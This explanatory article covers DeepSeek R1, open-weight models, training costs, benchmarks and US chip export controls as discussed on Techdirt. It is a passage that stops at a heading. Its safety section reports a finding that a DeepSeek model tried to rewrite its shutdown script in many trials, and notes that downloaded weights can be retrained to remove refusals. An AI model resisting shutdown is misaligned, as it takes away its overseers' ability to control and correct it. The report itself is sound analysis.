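# Techdirt on DeepSeek, open-weight AI models and OpenAI's distillation complaint

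## Techdirt and the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model named R1 that anyone could download for free. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. On several tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was then selling. Within a week technology shares had fallen sharply, and people in the industry were arguing over whether American companies could stay ahead by keeping their models proprietary. Techdirt, an American blog on technology, law and policy, treats Chinese open models as welcome competition and attacks proposals to shut them out.

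### Techdirt

Mike Masnick founded Techdirt in 1997 and still edits it. Outside contributors, including the author Glyn Moody, have also written for it. It mainly covers copyright, patents, privacy and free speech online, and has been sceptical of strong intellectual property rights for most of its existence. In a 2012 report on the entertainment industry, it argued that music and film companies were still making significant money despite years of online file sharing. In the same period it campaigned against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill in the US Congress. Yochai Benkler and colleagues later traced the coverage of that fight and ranked Techdirt above the established press in importance.

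OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs raised a question about who may object to copying, since newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over its own training data. A similar question had come up in 2009, when the singer Lily Allen copied an entire Techdirt post into her blog against music piracy. Masnick replied with a post on the double standard, and after some back and forth Allen took her blog down.

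Masnick has also long advocated openness. His essay *Protocols, Not Platforms* argued that online services should run on shared technical rules that anyone can build on, so that no single company controls access. The essay helped inspire the social network Bluesky, and Masnick sits on its board.

Techdirt applied these views to AI in *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’ Will Soon Be Mirrored*, published after the sale of TikTok's American business and well after R1's release. The article argues that American AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without making a profit and have raised their prices, while some of their customers have moved to Chinese models that cost less and keep improving. It predicts that the companies' friends in Washington will therefore try to keep those models out in the name of privacy and national security. Techdirt would rather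 let foreign models in and have well-staffed regulators hold every company to the same rules on privacy, security, labour and consumer rights.

The article never mentions DeepSeek. Its examples are Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and the delivery company DoorDash, which had adopted a Moonshot model. The article is good evidence of Techdirt's general view of cheap Chinese models, but much weaker evidence of what its writers thought of R1 in January 2025. It is also polemical in tone and offers little support for its interpretation of other people's motives. The claims about cost, quality and openness are easier to check, and R1 is the natural place to start because it first brought them to wide attention.

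### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer by training, set up with two former classmates to trade shares by algorithm. High-Flyer owned one hundred GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in 2015 and ten thousand by 2021, according to the London Review of Books' *AI Wars*. Liang launched DeepSeek in April 2023 as a research project with no commercial targets and the stated aim of achieving artificial general intelligence.

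DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it released in December 2024. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that V3 drew notice among American engineers because it came close to the best US models. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. It uses only about 37 billion of them on any one piece of text, because it consists of many small sub-networks and a switch that picks a few of them each time. This design, known as a mixture of experts, greatly reduces computation and partly explains the low training cost.

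DeepSeek's engineers then taught V3 to reason. They first tried pure reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. For each question the model wrote a group of answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward *r*, mainly for reaching the correct result, and the training method compared it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

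Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, but the method needs problems whose answers a program can check.

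The result, R1-Zero, raised its score on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, but it wrote poorly and mixed languages within an answer. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3, trained it on a few thousand readable worked examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

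The full R1 is too large for a home computer because its weights alone fill about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so DeepSeek also published six smaller models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that month that the smallest of them run on a decent consumer laptop. DeepSeek made all six by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). R1 was the teacher, and the students were existing open models from Alibaba and Meta.

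### Open-weight and open-source

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Anyone may use the model, change it, sell services built on it and train other models on its outputs, as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek had released V3 a month earlier on tighter terms, which prohibited certain uses of its weights.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon offered R1 on their own cloud services, ChinaFile reports, so customers could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek. Journalists had by then found that the model avoided or slanted answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Outsiders who had the weights could also try to change this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer such questions.

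Many people called R1 "open source". A typical headline, published in Fortune on the day of the market fall, was *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025). Truthdig's *Toward a People’s AI* calls the label inaccurate, which is true under the best-known definition of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published that definition in October 2024. The definition requires an AI system to come with its weights, the full code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

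DeepSeek published R1's weights, code for running the model and a technical paper on the method. It did not release the training data or training code. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had started a project named Open-R1 to rebuild the missing pieces. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, even if the developer withholds other parts.

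Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient, from models that only their developer can use to models that anyone can download, under widely varying licences. OpenAI's o1 was between the two, because the public could use it through an app or a paid interface but could not download its weights. Such models are usually called closed models, which is what the term means below.

Techdirt uses both "open source" and "open weight", and explains the second as meaning that a model's parameters are entirely visible to the user, which attracts businesses that want to inspect how the model works. The parameters are visible, but they are several hundred billion numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model learned or from which texts. Having the weights mostly gives a business control, because it can run the model on its own machines, adapt it, and keep using it if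 the developer raises prices or shuts down.

### The $5.6 million

The most repeated fact about DeepSeek in January 2025 was that it had built its model for under $6 million. The number comes from the technical report on V3, and the arithmetic is short. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

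Nearly all of this, 2.664 million hours, went on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Another 119,000 hours went on training V3 to handle longer documents, and 5,000 went on final adjustments. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pre-training lasted about 54 days. Nvidia had made this type of chip for China to fit within US export controls.

According to the report's next sentence, the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one part of a design to see how much that part contributes. The figure also excludes salaries, and since DeepSeek used its own chips, the $2 rent is an accounting assumption. Truthdig puts the company's total spending over its history at plausibly more than $500 million, about ninety times as much. The two amounts are compatible because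 the larger one includes the cost of building a laboratory that could attempt such a training run.

The figure also excludes R1, which DeepSeek had not yet released when it published the figure. Even well-informed writers conflated the two models; *It Wasn't Me*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives $5.6 million as DeepSeek's claimed cost for R1. DeepSeek's researchers disclosed R1's own training cost in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Turning V3 into R1 had taken about 147,000 GPU-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 to prepare training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At the same $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.87 million, which again excludes earlier research.

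The fair comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of the final training run of a similar American model, which companies seldom publish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek had spent several times less on a model that came out some months later. This was a real gain in efficiency, though far smaller than the one people inferred when they compared DeepSeek's figure with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

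### R1 against o1

DeepSeek published its own comparison with o1 when it released the model. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for Codeforces, where they are the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3 | 96.4 |
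| Codeforces | Programming contests | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| MMLU | General knowledge across 57 subjects | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so each is worth more than three points. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The only clear difference in the table is on graduate-level science, where o1 scored higher.

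o1 had a somewhat larger lead on ARC, a test from outside both companies that uses visual puzzles designed to resist memorised knowledge. According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek Don’t Panic*, R1 solved 15.8% of the puzzles and o1 solved 20.5% at its lowest effort setting. R1 cost $0.06 a question and o1 cost $0.43, about seven times as much. Lawfare reported a much wider gap, with R1 27 times cheaper than o1, which agrees with the two companies' list prices. But list prices are per unit of text, and the cost of an answer also depends on how much a model writes before reaching it.

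That week, Mowshowitz (2025) quoted the business scholar Ethan Mollick in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*. Mollick judged R1 a very good model, but not generally better than o1 or Anthropic's Claude. He thought much of the excitement came from R1 being free. Many people had used only the weaker free versions of American chatbots, so R1 was the first reasoning model they had seen.

R1 and o1 are now of historical interest. DeepSeek is on its fourth generation of models, and the programmer Simon Willison, who follows its releases on his blog, reports that the weights for the V4 models of April and July 2026 can be downloaded. DeepSeek released another V4 version in August through a paid interface only, and Willison could not confirm at the time whether it would release the weights.

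### The market fall of 27 January

By 26 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded app on Apple's App Store. The next day, investors sold technology shares. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, fell by about 17% and lost roughly $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell by about 3%.

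Investors seem to have reasoned that if a leading model needed only $5.6 million of computing, the world would need far fewer Nvidia chips than they had assumed when pricing its shares. Yet the figure had been public for a month, in a report with a clear account of what it omitted. Since then, R1 had been released and millions of people had tried it. Nvidia's shares recovered about 9% on the Tuesday. Mowshowitz suggested that even OpenAI might benefit, because people who had given up on chatbots after trying an early version of ChatGPT would see from R1 how far the technology had come, and OpenAI could borrow DeepSeek's published methods and win them over with better models of its own.

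## Open-weight models and the advantages of closed ones, 2023 to 2026

### The leaked Google memo

The belief that no company can keep a lead in language models is older than R1. In May 2023 someone leaked a memo by an unnamed Google engineer titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat, in business slang, is a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer wrote that while Google and OpenAI had been watching each other, "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch", meaning the open-source community. Zemlin (2025) quoted that line in *We Have No Moat*, three weeks after R1's release. Jim Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, so he had reason to like the argument.

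The engineer was reacting to a recent accident. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant for approved researchers, had leaked onto the internet, and hobbyists were soon adapting it very cheaply. Many used low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in large tables, and retraining a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves the table alone and learns a correction to it, built by multiplying two thin tables, B and A:

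new weights = old weights + B × A

If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original. One person with one good graphics card could try an idea in an evening and post the result for others to improve. The engineer expected people working this way to overtake companies whose giant models took months to retrain, and doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

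That was premature in 2023. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues tested small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. They found that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style, which impressed human raters, but had improved little on tasks outside their training examples. The hobbyists also depended on a base model that Meta had paid to train.

The technology blogger John Gruber found the memo cogent. Gruber (2023) thought that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed it too, and that this explained Altman's interest in regulation. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* makes the same accusation in its title. The article recalls that most people once assumed only Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had enough data and computing power to lead in AI, an assumption that newer companies had since undermined. OpenAI's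 own success is a good example, since it is not one of those four companies.

### Techdirt's case for open weights

Techdirt's later posts combine three claims that could each be true without the others: competitors can copy a leading model's capability, customers can easily switch, and openness speeds further invention.

Moody's main evidence on capability in Techdirt's *When People Realize How Good The Latest Chinese Open Source Models Are* (2025) is DeepSeek's V3.2, which Willison lists as a 685-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence. Moody quotes a ZDNet review that called the gap between open and closed models a technical problem that clever training could bridge, and an NBC News report that put Alibaba's Qwen models "within striking distance of America's best". Noah Smith's economics blog, Noahpinion, had argued after R1 that an outsider could draw lessons from a little-known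 Chinese company's success without first settling the disputes over its costs and chips. Quartz went further and suggested that there might be no moats in AI at all. R1 supports the claim that rivals can copy a capability quickly, since it came out four months after OpenAI first let the public try o1. But OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of who will reach the next capability first.

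The evidence on switching comes mostly from customers. NBC interviewed more than fifteen founders, engineers, investors and other experts, who said that American models still led but that many Chinese ones were cheaper, easier to customise and good enough for many uses. Moody adds that a company running a model on its own machines pays no usage fees and keeps its data in-house. Bode (2026), in the Techdirt article on the TikTok ban, cites DoorDash's technology chief, who called a Moonshot model "better quality" as well as cheaper. DeepSeek's paid interface accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can often switch by changing an address and a model name, although testing the new model on the company's own work takes longer.

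Masnick (2026) develops the claim about invention most fully. He compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that came to run most of the internet's servers. He expects companies to keep buying closed models for their hardest work, but thinks developers will build everything else on whichever open model is good and available, and that this model will become the infrastructure of the next generation of software. He thinks Chinese companies have understood this, and that American restrictions would only guarantee that the infrastructure is Chinese.

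This is hard to reconcile with the claim about switching. If developers can leave OpenAI by editing two lines, they can leave Moonshot the same way, and no model becomes entrenched. Masnick could reply that tools and habits form around a popular open model even though nobody has to pay its maker, and Linux did spread like that. The comparison with Linux is weaker on cost. Thousands of programmers, many of them on corporate payrolls, improve Linux and share the expense. A company that adapts Kimi doesn't help train the next version by doing so. Moonshot has to pay for that training itself, and can stop giving the resulting models away at any time.

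### DeepSeek in Chinese industry and government

China was an early test of what happens when anyone can build on a strong model. In Techdirt's *DeepSeek Is Already Being Applied Widely Across China's Industries*, published on 14 April 2025, Moody collected reports on the three months since R1's release. Huawei had used R1 to upgrade its phone assistant, letting users choose between a quick reply and "automatic deep thinking". Oppo, Honor, Vivo and Xiaomi had added similar features. More than twenty Chinese car brands had announced plans to build DeepSeek's models into their vehicles, mostly to improve existing functions such as voice control and mapping. Nearly a hundred hospitals had said they would use the models for work including diagnosis, medical imaging, checking records and finding new uses for drugs. Midea, the country's largest maker of home appliances, was selling DeepSeek air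 conditioners.

Moody says companies rushed to build on R1 because it was cheaper and easier than starting from scratch, and because many were proud that a Chinese laboratory had caught up with Silicon Valley despite American limits on chip sales. He also quotes Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, who said that China's government, companies and investors saw more opportunity in applications than in ever larger models.

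Most of this evidence consists of announcements, and a chatbot in an air conditioner may be useless. Still, it is good evidence that the model was adopted quickly. Competing firms took it up within weeks, which fits the claim that openness helps others to build.

The second half of Moody's article is about the Chinese state's use of AI. It cites a Chinese post, translated by the website China Digital Times, that collected accounts from more than a dozen local governments of how they used DeepSeek. A Communist Party media group in Shandong province used it to monitor public opinion online, spot "potential hazards" earlier and draft recommendations on how to respond. Propaganda departments used it to write press releases. Moody then cites Weber (2025), who predicted in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* that China would connect such models to its urban surveillance systems. Weber imagined AI agents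 that cancel a holiday booked by someone the state has confined to one area, or phone activists after a protest to warn them against joining the next one.

Weber's scenarios were forecasts, and the documented uses at the time were more routine. According to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, a Chinese think tank counted at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by that spring, but its use had so far been limited to customer and business services. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* describes broader official interest in using it to settle disputes, prevent unrest and write politically "correct" articles. Later in 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The procurement platform carries about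 25,000 notices a day, so this was a small share, but the foundation thought the focus on one company was significant.

Open weights probably made little difference to whether the Chinese government got a model, since it could have obtained a closed one from a Chinese company just as easily. But they did make deployment cheap for a county propaganda office. They also meant that the developer could not cut off a police force it did not want to serve, as it could if it ran the model itself. Weber worried more about export, and any government can now download the same weights.

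The political slant that journalists had noticed in R1 also persisted. China Media Project (2025) found Party bias in each new update of DeepSeek's model and said companies reusing the model did little or nothing to train it out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than closed American ones and gave more answers in line with Chinese official positions. Perplexity's retrained R1 had shown that a company with the weights could work on the bias, but most companies had no commercial reason to do so.

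### The lag between open and closed models

The idea that closed models have no moat is partly a claim about time, and researchers can measure it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts models on a single scale by giving each test a difficulty *D* and each model a capability *C*, and choosing the values that best fit a large collection of scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

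The number *a* describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch puts every test on the same scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given capability and the first open one.

In October 2025 Epoch estimated this lag at about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the three-month figure also counts open models from other countries, which partly explains the difference. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best closed models. CAISI tested V4 soon afterwards and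 estimated the gap at about eight months. Developers choose which results to publish, and questions from public tests can leak into training data, so CAISI's estimate deserves more weight. All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so they tend to understate the closed companies' lead.

Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap in July 2026. Bode links to a Fortune article that placed it close to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model. Masnick, who wanted K3 to do well, judged it not quite as good as the leading closed models. He also concedes that he expects any model trained on a closed model's answers to stay some way behind, because its developer must first get access to the leading model and then spend time training. The strongest models on general sale in December 2026 are still closed.

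Whether customers will pay for a lead of a few months depends on what mistakes cost them. Suppose a closed model charges $2 a task and gets 80% right, while an open one costs $0.20 and gets 60% right. If repairing each failure takes $5 of a person's time, the closed model costs $3 a task in all and the open one $2.20. If a repair costs $20, the totals are $6 and $8.20, and the closed model is cheaper. The totals are equal when a repair costs $9. These numbers are invented, but they show how a delivery company could sensibly move to Moonshot while a law firm or a software company stays with Anthropic. They also show why the closed model's developer has to keep improving it, since customers would have no reason to pay $2 once the open model also got 80% right.

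### Revenue, profit and Meta's closed model

Sales suggest that many customers do have expensive mistakes to avoid. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, went from about $9 billion then to more than $30 billion by April 2026. That growth came after Moody suggested in December 2025 that investors might abandon the AI boom once they noticed how good the free Chinese models were.

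Bode's complaint that American AI companies make no profit can hold even when their revenue is growing rapidly, because a company can sell a great deal at a loss, and the next model usually costs more to train than the last. Bode also notes that Uber had publicly questioned what it got for its spending on AI, and that commentators were discussing a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If cheap open models limit what a closed company can charge for last year's capability, it has to recover its costs during the few months when it is ahead, so it could lead the field for a decade and still be a bad investment. Techdirt's argument about profit is stronger than its suggestion that closed models have no lead.

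Open developers face the same costs and have even fewer sources of revenue. Meta was the most important of them until 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because its business did not depend on selling access to AI. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new and very expensive AI division, without releasing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta, whose leaked weights had inspired the Google memo, now had a closed model as its best one. The decision shows that the supply of open models depends on a few companies' strategies, which is the weak point in the comparison with Linux, but it does not show that open models perform worse.

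Others have moved toward open models. Moody reports that OpenAI released its first open model in five years in August 2025, and that the Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, followed with Olmo 3 in November. The White House had called for more open models that July.

### The safety objection and the open-weights letter

The main argument for keeping some models closed concerns misuse. A company that runs its own model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters and monitoring. People who download the weights avoid the filters and monitoring, and they can weaken the refusals with further training, often by the same cheap methods that the Google engineer admired. Perplexity used this freedom to remove censorship from R1, and others can use it to remove refusals. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block an abusive customer, but it cannot recall weights that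 people have already downloaded. Moody (2026) argues in Techdirt that the spread of local AI models makes copyright harder to enforce. It makes safety regulations harder to enforce for the same reasons.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found in November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A careful business could add its own filters to a downloaded model, but a criminal would not.

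In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open weights, Nvidia organised an industry open letter defending them, which Masnick quotes and largely endorses. Its signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and also "across cloud chips, applications, and services", which lowers costs and spreads the benefits. They add that customers who hold the weights can control their own data, evaluate and adapt the model, and avoid dependence on one supplier. Independent evaluation is a safety benefit, since outsiders can study a downloaded model in ways that a paid interface does not allow. But the freedom to adapt a model is also the basis of the objection to open weights, because customers can use it for harmful purposes.

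The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, and gains when thousands of them run their own instead of renting from three laboratories. OpenAI and Google, which earn far more from their closed models than from their open ones, signed the letter days late, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic, which had released no open weights, was the only leading laboratory that had still not signed when Masnick wrote on 29 July. He treats its explanations as self-serving, and it would certainly benefit from fewer free rivals. A commercial motive on either side does not show whether a particular model is safe to release.

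DeepSeek has since accepted part of the objection. In a policy published on 3 December 2026, it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, partly because outsiders can then inspect how a model behaves. But it now requires one approval to offer a model online and a separate one to release the weights, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed ones. The comparison makes sense for a model that only matches what is available, since another copy of an existing capability adds little danger. It is much less reassuring for an open model that is clearly better than all the others, which is the kind DeepSeek is trying to build.

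## Chip export controls and proposed bans on Chinese models, 2022 to 2026

### The chip rules and the H800

A Chinese company needs advanced chips to train a model worth publishing, and the US government has tried to limit the supply since October 2022. That month the Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would usually refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making them. It said that China was using such technology for advanced weapons, military decision-making and surveillance of its own citizens.

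The 2022 rules caught a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for how fast it calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both. Nvidia kept the H100's calculating speed, cut its link speed by more than half and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed and began judging chips mainly by a single number:

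total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H800 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, so Nvidia had to stop selling the H800. It then designed a much slower chip for China, the H20.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
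|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Prohibited since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Legal at first, licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Prohibited at first, case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

DeepSeek could therefore buy H800s legally in 2023 and train V3 on 2,048 of them in late 2024, a year after the ban. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have produced the reported results on that hardware. It found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls, but could not confirm the number of chips, because it is hard to infer from a finished model what hardware trained it. An earlier paper from the university, *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), concluded that DeepSeek had exploited gaps and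 lags in the rules.

The H800's slow links were a handicap because V3's sub-networks are spread across many chips, and each fragment of text has to be sent to the chips that hold the ones it needs. DeepSeek's engineers limited each fragment to at most four machines, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

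### Scarcity as a spur to efficiency

Techdirt's posts on Chinese AI contain little about chip controls. In April 2025 Moody quoted a Wired report that people in China saw DeepSeek's efficient models as a response to American policy, and that DeepSeek's success had "fueled a growing belief in China that those measures may eventually fail". In *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’* (2026), Bode mentioned in passing that the Trump administration had failed to block China's access to next-generation chips, without explaining why controls should fail.

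Two days after the market fall, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls had pushed Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that their American counterparts had neglected. Engineers with almost unlimited computing power have little reason to use it carefully, he wrote, while Chinese engineers knew that they could not reach the top by adding more chips. He expected China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it both the hardware and the better methods. He also pointed to a black market in restricted chips and to Chinese companies' use of computers abroad, which lets them run calculations on chips they do not possess. He thought the United States should try to stay ahead of its rivals by investing at home, because trying to hinder them could help them.

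V3 gives this argument some support, since a company with H100s would not have needed to work so hard around slow links. But 8-bit arithmetic and the mixture-of-experts design save money on any chip, and Google's researchers had published work on such designs years before the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips.

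### The defence of the controls

The most detailed reply came from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the policy, but his main argument is arithmetical. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. A model as good as the American leaders of early 2024 should then have cost about a quarter as much a year later. He judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of about two in cost, so the expected saving was:

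4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper

By that estimate, a V3 that cost an eighth as much as its American predecessors would have matched the trend exactly, and Amodei doubted that it was even that cheap. The new development was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected reduction.

He then argued that cheaper training makes companies spend more. In his example, a $10 million model can do 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40% for $5 million, but a company that can afford $100 million will still spend it and get a better model. If efficiency multiplies the value of every chip, a country with more chips gains more from the same discovery. This is a good argument against the view that efficient methods make chips unimportant, but it is less effective against Villasenor's claim that the controls had caused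 the discoveries.

Amodei denied that too. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation (H100s, H800s and H20s), worth about $1 billion, so it was not very short of chips. He guessed that it had a third to a half as many as the major American companies. Any H100s among them must have been smuggled, he wrote, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion, and he wanted the controls to stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful AI to need in 2026 or 2027.

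Other defenders included the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025) that R1 did not invalidate the controls. According to *Analysts debate export-control strategy* (2025), he saw their purpose as denying China a whole computing ecosystem, so one excellent model did not prove that they had failed. In *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called it short-sighted to infer from the efficiency gains that controls were futile. Companies train on chips they bought a year or two earlier, so the October 2023 ban would start to hurt only once American laboratories had moved to a newer generation that their Chinese rivals could not buy. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recommended smarter controls.

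### Evidence since 2025

The disagreement is about what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Villasenor's argument implies that it would have found fewer efficient methods, while Amodei's implies that it would have found the same ones and trained a better model. Nobody can test this directly, but the two positions lead to different predictions. If scarcity drives discovery, Chinese laboratories should catch up, and laboratories with plenty of chips should be slow to improve their methods. If the controls work with a delay, the Chinese lag should grow as older stocks of chips become outdated.

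So far the lag has neither clearly grown nor clearly shrunk. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind American models, and in 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. The two estimates used different methods, and eight months is a larger gap in ability if progress has sped up. DeepSeek's own account favours the defenders of export controls. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing.

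Companies with plenty of chips were also improving their methods, which counts against the idea that engineers need scarcity to become efficient. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result from less computing. Most of these gains are small, about 1.2 times, but a few are as large as ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4 and beat it on almost all tests at about a tenth of the price.

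AI companies also need chips for more than the final training run. V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which 50,000 H800s could supply in about 56 hours. DeepSeek's reported stock included slower chips and would have needed somewhat longer, but the run still used a small part of the company's reported computing power. Amodei wrote that AI companies use their other chips to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that are not yet ready. A strong argument for the controls is that they limit how many ideas a Chinese laboratory can test and how many customers it can serve, even if they do not prevent the final training run.

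Chinese chips could make the controls irrelevant in the long run. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that Huawei might not be able to make enough of them. That August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Ascend chips, then gone back to training on Nvidia's. But the Beijing company Zhipu, which the US had put on a trade blacklist in January 2025, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. A month later it released GLM-5, a large open-weight language model, and many reports said it had trained this on Ascend chips too. Zhipu's technical report gives more detail on adapting the finished model to run on Chinese chips, which is much easier than training on them. If Zhipu did train GLM-5 on Ascend chips, they are good enough for training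 a strong model, though the cost and the number of chips needed would matter as much as whether it could be done.

American policy has meanwhile loosened, which makes the controls harder to judge. The Trump administration cancelled a worldwide system of chip quotas that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the far more powerful H200 in return for 25%, and the Commerce Department issued rules for those licences in January 2026. The Cipher Brief describes the approach as an attempt to keep some leverage through controlled access, and reports critics' fear that American companies would be financing their own replacements. The Chinese government, wary for its own reasons, discouraged companies from buying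 the H20. By July 2026, when Bode wrote that Washington had failed to block China's access to chips, the US government had been willing to license H200 sales to China for some months.

### The Hawley bill and OpenAI's request

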